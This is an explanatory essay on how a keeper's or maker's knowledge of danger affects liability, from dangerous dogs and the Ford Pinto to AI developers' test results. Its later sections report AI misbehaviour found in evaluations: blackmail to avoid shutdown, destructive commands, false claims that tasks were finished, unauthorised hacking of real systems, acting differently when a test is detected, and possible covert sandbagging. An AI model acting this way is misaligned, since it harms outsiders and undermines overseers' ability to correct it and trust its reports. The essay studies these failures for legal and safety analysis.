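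- (b) that likelihood was due to characteristics not normally found in the species, or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
- (c) the keeper knew of those characteristics.

The keeper has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. The keeper also has a defence against claims by some trespassers.

The second half of requirement (b) has caused most of the difficulty. Shortly after midnight on August 29, 1996, something frightened three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley in Devon. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a main road, where one of them crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent in fencing the field. Their horses were not unusual either, because any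 horse may bolt if frightened enough.

English judges had read requirement (b) in two ways, which *Bodey v Hall* (2011) traces to the cases of *Cummings* and *Breeden*. On the first reading, bolting counts because horses do it only in particular circumstances, when they are frightened. On the second, it doesn't count because it is normal for a horse in those circumstances. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, chose the first reading by three votes to two, so the Henleys had to pay.

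The argument for the second reading is that domestic animals are rarely dangerous all the time, so requirement (b) excludes very little if behaviour counts whenever it is limited to particular circumstances. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, acknowledged this difficulty but gave an example of a danger that would still fall outside the rule. *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, a summary of the case, records his example of a cow, which can cause severe damage simply because it is large and heavy. A cow is heavy at all times, so its weight does not satisfy requirement (b).

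Nicholls also gave policy arguments for each side. One is that a person who chooses to keep an animal that can be dangerous might fairly bear the risk. The other is that everyone might have to accept the ordinary risks of common animals as part of "the normal give and take of life". He thought Parliament had to choose between them, and that the court only had to interpret what Parliament had written.

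The majority's reading also changes what a keeper has to know. Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* describes a later case about a horse that reared under an unskilled rider. The Court of Appeal held that it was enough for the keeper to know that horses in general tend to rear in such circumstances, even without knowing of any earlier occasion when this horse had reared. For this kind of danger, general knowledge of the species replaces notice about the individual animal, and almost anyone experienced with horses has that knowledge.

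Unlike the English rule, American strict liability covers only dangers "abnormal" to the animal's class. Under the English rule, Rhodes might have recovered from MacHugh without proving negligence. He would have had to show that rams tend to attack people at particular times, such as when they are with ewes, and that MacHugh knew this after more than thirty years of breeding sheep.

The Act also counts some knowledge that the keeper did not personally have. An employee's knowledge of the dangerous characteristic is enough if the employee was in charge of the animal, so an employer cannot avoid liability just because a groom never passed on what he had seen. If the keeper is the head of a household, the knowledge of a child under sixteen who also keeps the animal counts too.

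Judges have complained about section 2(2) for decades. Nicholls blamed the drafter's "zeal for brevity", and Horse & Hound's *Lords rule on owner liability* reported a call for Parliament to redraft the Act. Courts were still applying it over twenty years later. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) covers a rider who fell from a horse and failed to establish liability. Even the words "unless restrained" in requirement (a) needed discussion in that case.

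### Statutes that drop the notice requirement

Many legislatures have avoided these disputes in dog cases by making owners liable regardless of what they knew. New South Wales had such a law by 1898. Washington has a statute much like California's, but it covers only dogs, so it did not help Rhodes.

The Illinois Animal Control Act goes further. It originally applied only to dogs, but in 1973 the legislature added the words "or other animal". The Act covers injuries as well as attacks. The victim must prove that the defendant's animal caused the injury without provocation, and that the victim was behaving peaceably in a place where they had a right to be. "Owner" includes anyone who keeps or harbours the animal, or knowingly lets it stay on premises they occupy. A friend who lets a visitor's dog stay in the house could be liable for a bite, even if neither had any reason to distrust the dog.

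Under Illinois common law, the victim must prove that the owner knew of the danger, and the owner must prove provocation. Under the Act, the victim need not prove the owner's knowledge but must prove that there was no provocation. The model jury instruction defines provocation as anything, intentional or not, that would reasonably be expected to make a normal animal react in the same way. A toddler who steps on a dog's tail might therefore provoke it, but a court could still ask whether a normal dog would have bitten so severely.

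Victims in Illinois can use the statute and the common law together, though according to the commentary, most will probably prefer the statute. Removing the notice requirement makes it easier for them to recover, but the court decisions cannot show whether it also reduces the number of bites. In theory, an owner who will have to pay for a first bite has a reason to learn about the dog's temper before it bites anyone. But owners who had no way of finding out are also liable, and an insurer may pay instead of the owner. Even under these statutes, notice matters in deciding whether an owner should be punished as well as made to compensate the victim.

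## Punishment for owners and makers who knew

An owner who knew of a danger and carried on regardless may have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation, or face a criminal sentence. Constructive knowledge can be enough for strict liability, but punishment usually depends on what the owner actually knew.

### The standard for punitive damages

Section 908 of the Restatement (Second), quoted in *Kirkbride v. Lisbon Contractors, Inc.*, allows punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because of the defendant's "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In setting the amount, a jury may consider how bad the conduct was, how much harm it caused and how rich the defendant is.

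Reckless indifference can cover people who wish nobody harm. In *Smith v. Wade*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that most American courts had never required actual malicious intent. But carelessness is not enough. LSU Law Center's *Punitive Damages* quotes a ruling that excludes "mere inadvertence, mistake or errors of judgment". An owner who fences in a dog known to bite, but misjudges how high it can jump, is strictly liable for the next bite but probably doesn't deserve punishment.

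The wording of the test for punitive damages is changing. Members of the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a new volume on tort remedies in 2026, according to The ALI Adviser. The institute reports that Hawai'i's highest court has already adopted a draft section from it, in a dispute between two brothers over a muffler shop. The draft allows punitive damages against a defendant who "recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of harm".

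California courts ask whether the defendant consciously disregarded the safety of others, meaning that the defendant knew harm was probable and deliberately failed to avoid it. An owner whose dog has lunged at every visitor for a month has the required knowledge, because the owner knows the dog will probably bite one if somebody leaves the door open. It is not enough to know, as every dog owner does, that a dog might bite someone.

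### The killing of Diane Whipple

In *People v. Knoller*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2007, the defendant had received an unusually long series of warnings about her dogs. Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers in San Francisco. They acquired two Presa Canarios, Bane (150 pounds) and Hera (130 pounds), through a lawsuit connected with a prison inmate's plan to breed fighting dogs. Janet Coumbs, who had been raising the dogs, told Knoller that they had killed her sheep. In March 2000 a veterinarian wrote to Knoller that the dogs had no training and "would be a liability in any household", and mentioned a boy who had recently lost an arm to large dogs. When the couple collected the dogs, Coumbs told them that Hera should be shot and that she was worried about Bane too.

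Noel and Knoller moved the dogs into their sixth-floor apartment. Over the following months, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. Hera bit a neighbor, and one of the dogs lunged at the stomach of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Both charged a postal carrier, who testified that he had been terrified for his life. During a dog fight, Bane bit Noel's finger so badly that Noel needed surgery. Two people told Noel to use a muzzle, and a trainer advised the couple to have the dogs trained and use a choke collar. They did not follow this advice. Knoller admitted in a letter that she wasn't strong enough to handle Bane.

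On January 26, 2001, Knoller was bringing Bane, leashed but unmuzzled, back from the roof when the dog dragged her across the lobby towards Diane Whipple, who lived on the same floor. One of the dogs had bitten Whipple's hand the month before, and she had been checking the hallway before going out. Bane killed Whipple, and the autopsy found more than 77 injuries. Knoller testified that she had tried to shield Whipple with her body and had never imagined that a "gentle and loving" dog could do such a thing.

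The jury convicted both owners of involuntary manslaughter and of keeping a mischievous animal that killed someone. It also convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. In California, that crime does not require an intention to kill. Malice can be inferred from how a person treats a known danger, which lawyers call implied malice. The judges disagreed about what Knoller had to know for her conduct to meet that standard.

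The trial judge thought a murder conviction required Knoller to have known that her conduct had a high probability of killing someone. He was certain both owners knew the dogs would badly hurt somebody one day, but he believed Knoller when she said she hadn't expected a death, so he ordered a new trial on the murder charge. The Court of Appeal reversed his order, holding that conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough.

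The Supreme Court of California rejected the Court of Appeal's standard as too low and the trial judge's as too high. Murder requires awareness of a danger to life, not just of serious injury, but a person can consciously disregard that danger without thinking that death is likely. Under the correct test, the defendant must have deliberately done something naturally dangerous to life, known that it endangered someone's life, and acted with conscious disregard for life.

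Under this test, the prosecution had to prove that Knoller understood, from what she knew of the dogs, that somebody could die. The dogs did not need to have killed a person before, but repeated bites alone would not be enough.

The trial judge had also been troubled that prosecutors had not charged Noel with murder, since he considered Noel more culpable than Knoller. The higher court replied that Noel was not there. Knoller had chosen to take an unmuzzled dog she could not control through a building where she was likely to meet people. Noel knew much the same as she did, but he did not make that decision that day.

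The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration under the correct test. In 2008 another judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life in prison, up from four years for manslaughter.

### Official warnings about dogs

The warnings in *Knoller* came from private individuals, and Knoller denied or played down most of them at trial. An official designation avoids much of this dispute over what the owner knew, because a public authority decides that the dog is dangerous and tells the owner, as the ward authorities did at Eshnunna.

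California's Food and Agricultural Code designates dangerous dogs at two levels. A dog is "potentially dangerous" if, for example, it bites someone without provocation and causes an injury that isn't severe, or if people have to defend themselves against it twice within three years while away from its owner's property. An animal control or police officer who has investigated the dog can ask for a hearing before a court or a local hearing body. The owner receives notice, can present evidence and can appeal for a new hearing.

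If the designation stands, the owner must keep the dog indoors or in a yard that is secure against both the dog escaping and children entering. Outside, a responsible adult must have it on a strong leash. The state's list of duties for these dogs doesn't include a muzzle or insurance, but cities and counties can impose stricter rules. The fine for a breach is up to $500. If the dog repeats the behavior after its owner has been notified, the authorities can have it declared "vicious". They can then have it destroyed if it is a significant threat, and can bar the owner from keeping dogs for up to three years. A dog that causes no more trouble for three years comes off the list of designated dogs, a far longer test than the three days of good behavior that Rabbi Yehuda required of an ox.

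In England, anyone can complain to a magistrates' court under the Dogs Act 1871 that a dog is dangerous and not under proper control. After hearing the owner, the magistrates can order the owner to control the dog, or order its destruction, even if it has never injured anyone. The order can require a muzzle or lead, or ban the dog from certain places. An owner who disobeys an order to control the dog faces a fine of up to £1,000 and can lose the right to keep dogs.

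English law also punishes some owners who have had no warning. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it a crime to let any dog get dangerously out of control, with a maximum sentence of 14 years if the dog kills someone. Notice affects the sentence, because judges treat a failure to respond to official warnings as a sign of high culpability. The Act also bans certain types of dog, including the XL Bully since 2024. Owners with an exemption must have insurance and keep the dog muzzled and on a lead in public, however gentle it is.

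Individual designations work only if someone reports the dog. Whipple and her partner didn't even complain to their building's management about the bite because they wanted nothing to do with the owners. One of the postal workers in *Flanders* didn't report the dog at the window either.

### Ford's crash tests

A manufacturer can get the same kind of warning from its own tests. In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured.

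In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal set out what Ford had known, taking the evidence in the light most favorable to the victims. The Pinto's styling left only nine or ten inches between the rear axle and the bumper to absorb a crash, and the fuel tank was in that space. Ford tested prototypes and finished cars against a proposed federal standard that would limit fuel leaks in a crash at 20 miles per hour. At 21 miles per hour, the tank moved forward and burst, in one case on a bolt head. Modified cars passed, including one with a rubber lining in the tank and another with two reinforcing beams. The court listed changes that would have cost a total of $15.30 a car and kept the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one in the accident.

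The results went up the chain of command to the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that they went ahead with production to save money.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive award was excessive and gave Grimshaw a choice between accepting $3.5 million and facing a new trial. The appeal court upheld the reduced award. Gray's family received $559,680 in compensation but no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in wrongful death claims.

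The court justified the punishment partly by arguing that a manufacturer might otherwise treat compensation as a cost of doing business. Viscusi (2015) gives one reason for this concern in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. Compensation for a death consists largely of lost earnings and is about a tenth of the value that safety regulators put on preventing one. But the reduced award of $3.5 million was small compared with what Ford could save by leaving its cars unchanged. Changing the roughly 1.4 million cars that it later recalled would have cost about $21 million, at $15.30 each. The award alone would not have made the changes worthwhile, so deterrence depended on other victims suing too.

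Ford also objected that the trial judge had told the jury to consider the company's disregard of the "possible results" of its conduct. Almost any design could be safer, so nearly every manufacturer knows that injury is possible. The appeal court agreed that the test should refer to probable injury. It upheld the verdict anyway, because the victims' lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain.

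This distinction is hard to apply to mass-produced goods. If a fault gives each car a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone, a company that sells two million cars can expect about 20 deaths, although almost every buyer will be safe. If "probable" meant only that someone would eventually be hurt, every carmaker would meet the test. The evidence against Ford was more specific, because Ford's tests showed what would happen to a Pinto's fuel tank in an ordinary kind of collision.

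### Schwartz's correction

The popular version of the case centers on a Ford memo that appeared to weigh lives against profits. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because a cost-benefit analysis showed that the changes wouldn't be profitable. The magazine printed the figures from *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The memo valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, added injuries and burned vehicles, and put the total benefit of preventing them at $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137 million.

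Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in 1991 that much of this story was wrong. *A Voice of Reason* (Page, 2002) explains that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo did not concern rear-end collisions, and it covered far more cars than the Pinto. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator. Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), an essay hostile to such lawsuits, adds that the memo did not compare the cost of the changes with the cost of being sued.

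Schwartz also thought critics had exaggerated the danger. Mother Jones estimated at least 500 burn deaths, while Schwartz's figure for deaths in Pinto rear-end fires was 27. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) lists the comparisons Schwartz used in its notes. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, slightly below the 7.3 for all small cars, but that figure includes fires unrelated to rear impacts. In a different analysis, the rate of fatal fires after rear impacts was 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for other small cars, or about 22 percent higher for the Pinto. Even this comparison is uncertain, partly because one of the other cars, the Volkswagen Beetle, did not have its fuel tank at the back.

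These corrections weaken the case for calling the Pinto uniquely deadly, but they don't change the crash test results. The appeal court relied on a different document, an April 1971 report on the savings from postponing changes to fuel systems. Schwartz himself concluded that a reasonable person could fault Ford for leaving out improvements that cost $9 a car. Viscusi argues that juries may punish a company simply for having analyzed the danger, which is a risk for other manufacturers.

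Indiana prosecutors also charged Ford with reckless homicide over a later Pinto crash, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

### Time to act and a precaution not taken

Knoller had ten months between the veterinarian's letter and the killing. Six months before Ford built Gray's car, its managers discussed the report on postponing changes. Each had been told of a specific danger, had time to respond, and had a cheap precaution available, such as a muzzle or a few dollars' worth of parts.

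Punishment would be harder to justify if any of these facts were different. If the first warning about Bane had come on the morning of the attack, Knoller would have had little chance to act on it. If she had heard only a vague remark that big dogs can be trouble, she would not have learned from it that someone might die. And if she had muzzled Bane and the strap had broken, she could still have been strictly liable for the harm, but it would have been hard to say she had consciously disregarded the danger.

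## What evaluations tell developers about their agents

Ford learned from its own crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank could burst at 21 miles per hour. AI developers also test their products before release and publish many of the results in system cards, which report on a model's evaluations and safeguards. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that such technical research helps answer two questions about a developer whose system has caused harm: "Did they know? Should they have known?"

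How well a test result answers these questions depends on whether the testers saw a specific act, such as the theft of a password, or only a general tendency, and on whether that act was the same kind as the later harm. It also matters whether the testers provoked the act and whether the developer has since replaced the version they tested. Courts and rabbis asked similar questions about oxen and dogs. The developers and evaluators discussed here do not make that comparison, so what follows about notice is analogy, not settled law.

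### Capability and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a propensity test measures what it tends to do. For a dog, the first would measure the strength of its jaws and the second its temper.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of its abilities, so the results give only a lower bound on what it can do.

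OpenAI had a similar difficulty that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that its next model had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By the time it released the model in September, OpenAI was sure the model had these abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. Astra was therefore capable of more harm, even though it tended to behave better.

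A developer learns from a capability finding how bad an attack by the model could be, much as a farmer knows how badly a ram could hurt someone. That is a reason to take more care, but it isn't notice that this particular model is inclined to attack anyone.

### Simulated scenarios

To measure propensity, researchers often put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it. Anthropic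 knew of no similar case in real use.

Blackmail is a specific act, but the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to pursue their goals. Their situation partly resembles that of the arena ox, which the rabbis spared because people had made it gore. However, nobody had trained these models to blackmail or asked them to.

The Restatement makes an animal's owner strictly liable only for dangerous propensities "abnormal to its class". If most leading models will blackmail in this situation, none of their developers has notice of anything abnormal. A victim could reply that blackmail has become an ordinary danger of the class, like a bull's charge, and that every developer has to guard against it.

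OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra was closer to everyday work. The company ran the model on more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks weren't each designed to provoke misbehavior, so the results are better evidence of how the model behaves when left alone. Still, each remaining flag was a small warning about the version that OpenAI was about to release.

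### Adversarial testing

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an adversarial test of AI agents in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents on isolated virtual machines and recruited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, a chat channel, a lasting memory and unrestricted power to run commands on its machine. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

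The researchers impersonated owners, tried to exhaust the agents' computing resources and hid instructions in material the agents would read. They describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and ran destructive commands. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that supposedly threatened someone's confidentiality, so it disabled its whole email client. It did not properly check that the information was gone. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Other attacks failed, including a request for help faking an email's sender.

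The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

The testers plainly provoked these agents, but anyone who gives an agent a public email address should expect strangers to do the same. The Talmud considered a similar argument for holding a dog's owner liable when someone else sets the dog on a victim.

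Deciding who has notice is harder. Some of the failures depended on the access the agents had and on OpenClaw, the open-source software that connected the models to their tools. OpenClaw had bugs, and the researchers upgraded it partway through the study. The study is a stronger warning to a deployer who gives an agent the same tools and freedom than to the model's developer, which may have no say in what access each deployer grants.

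### When tests reached real targets

Some evaluations have harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

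Mythos 5's behavior was the most worrying. It registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security vendor's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

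Earlier system cards had described milder examples of both faults. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. A developer can learn little about hacking from price-fixing, and Rav Pappa would not have extended a warning from one to the other. The search for credentials is much closer to what Mythos 5 did. The New York judges in *Miller* might have accepted it as notice, since they let a jury connect a dog's habit of pulling towards other dogs with an attack on one.

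Anthropic considers the incidents more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5 as better behaved than most earlier Claude models, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. A developer can know that a model is reckless without knowing how severe its misbehavior will be. *Knoller* involved a similar gap, between knowing that a dog will hurt someone and knowing that it may kill.

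Anthropic now has a more exact warning from a simulated version of the exercise, which it built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 percent. These figures concern particular versions and a kind of act that has already harmed real companies. However, the testers designed the simulation to draw out such behavior, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack and the released models have safeguards that the tests left out.

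A second tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, saw similar conduct in its own cyber tests. Axios reports that the Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the access was not the result of a configuration error. Rabbi Yehuda wanted testimony about three separate days because a single day's goring might be a passing fit. For the same reason, similar acts seen by two testers in different settings are a stronger warning than acts seen by one.

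### Monitoring of internal use

Developers also use their own agents at work and can watch what the agents do. OpenAI monitors the full record of its models' actions and written reasoning inside the company and has extended a similar system to outside customers whose Astra agents use tools. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

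Of all the evidence a developer can collect, this is most like an owner seeing a dog snarl at visitors, because nobody has provoked the agent and it is the version in use. But the developer has to search for it. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out and found nothing else as serious.

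For about seven months, a record of the January attack existed, but nobody at Anthropic knew what it showed. Like Sulyma, the Intel employee who had not read the documents about the retirement funds, the company had no actual knowledge. Whether it had constructive knowledge would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have searched those transcripts sooner. A court may find that harder to decide than whether the Goodfellows should have noticed a 70-pound dog hitting the window.

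### Models that recognize a test

A test is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere if the model acts differently when it detects the test. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it said the scenario was a test.

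More recent models often remark that someone may be testing them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to the real world. The original Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to dismiss the figure, because that model also wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

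Maimonides let a forewarned ox regain ordinary status if it stayed calm while children played with it. This test works because the ox doesn't know that the children are there to test it. If it knew, it could stay calm during the test without having become any less dangerous.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests of it. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, OpenAI admits in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This makes it harder for a developer to argue later that the test results had reassured it, though the admission is not notice of any particular danger.

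### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before a planned October release, because of problems found in its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

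This comes close to notice in the legal sense, because the tests identified particular kinds of act in the exact version that OpenAI meant to sell. If the company had released it anyway, and the model had deleted a customer's files without asking and then reported that they were safe, the customer could have compared OpenAI to an owner who sees a dog snap at guests and still lets it greet them at the door.

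Withholding a model from customers does not remove all the danger, because staff may still use it and a model can harm outsiders before its release, as happened at Hugging Face. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well.

The episode also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorized scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to do so. A bad result may be stronger evidence, since successive models often share much of their training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model exceeds its instructions and harms someone, the victim could cite the tests of GPT-6.1 as a warning, and OpenAI would need to show what it had done to correct the fault.

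### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can also warn a developer that its own evidence is weak. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a very low risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from very low to low because it had become less certain. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misbehavior is low, and that severe and pervasive misbehavior that tests have not found is very unlikely.

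In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess, in this review for METR, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

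In form, this resembles the warning that the ward authorities gave an ox's owner at Eshnunna, although METR has no official power. But METR warned Anthropic about its checks and did not report that a particular model had done a particular thing. Such a warning would matter most in a negligence claim, where a court would ask what a reasonable developer does after learning that its checks could miss something serious.

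Evaluators like METR depend on developers for access. For its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) was unpaid and had ten business days to run its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A developer's notice depends on everything it has seen, so the published results may understate what it knew.

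### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times and sees no misbehavior. If the runs are independent and the true rate of misbehavior is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 1,000 incidents.

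As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n. The table applies this to tests of different sizes.

| Clean runs | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Incidents in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if a test on the scale of OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks had found nothing, dozens of incidents could still occur when a company runs the model a million times. The owner of one dog that has been gentle for years can reasonably expect it not to hurt anyone on a given afternoon. The company is more like a carmaker whose cars have a defect that is unlikely to kill any one buyer but will almost certainly kill somebody.

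A small test can easily miss a real problem. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among the first 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If each run had carried that risk independently, a developer who reviewed 3,000 of them would have had an 88 percent chance of finding no affected runs. The actual runs were not independent, since four of the six affected runs attacked the same target.

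The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Clean runs on other exercises, however many, would not have revealed the rate on that one.

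## Developer knowledge in lawsuits over AI harm

On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They alleged that the company had been "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Injured people and state governments now make similar allegations in many American lawsuits. How much a developer's knowledge matters depends on the legal claim.

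### What each claim requires

| Claim or remedy | What the victim must prove | What the developer must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the harm | A danger that a reasonable developer would have foreseen |
| Defective design | The product's design was defective and caused the harm | Nothing, where liability is strict |
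| Failure to warn | The developer gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the harm | A risk that experts knew of or could have discovered at the time |
| Punitive damages | The developer consciously disregarded the danger | The danger itself |

In a negligence claim, what the developer could foresee affects which harms it can be held liable for and how much care it had to take. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fraud by AI agents is already foreseeable because leading models have behaved deceptively in tests. On this argument, a developer might have to guard against fraud even if its own model had never deceived anyone.

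In a design claim, courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The developer's test results can help prove that it was, as Ford's did. Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under that test the developer's knowledge hardly matters.

A failure-to-warn claim usually requires some knowledge of the risk, even where the liability is called strict. In California, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known or knowable, given the science available when the company supplied the product. A developer whose own tests had revealed the risk could hardly argue that it was unknowable.

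California also limits whose knowledge can justify punitive damages against a company. An officer, director or managing agent must have acted with conscious disregard, or have authorized or ratified the conduct. A worrying test result that an engineer never shared might therefore support a negligence claim but not punitive damages. Victims therefore have a reason to focus on what a company's chief executive knew.

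### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. TIME reported that the family's lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. They would need to prove something like that to win punitive damages, but not for strict liability for a defective design.

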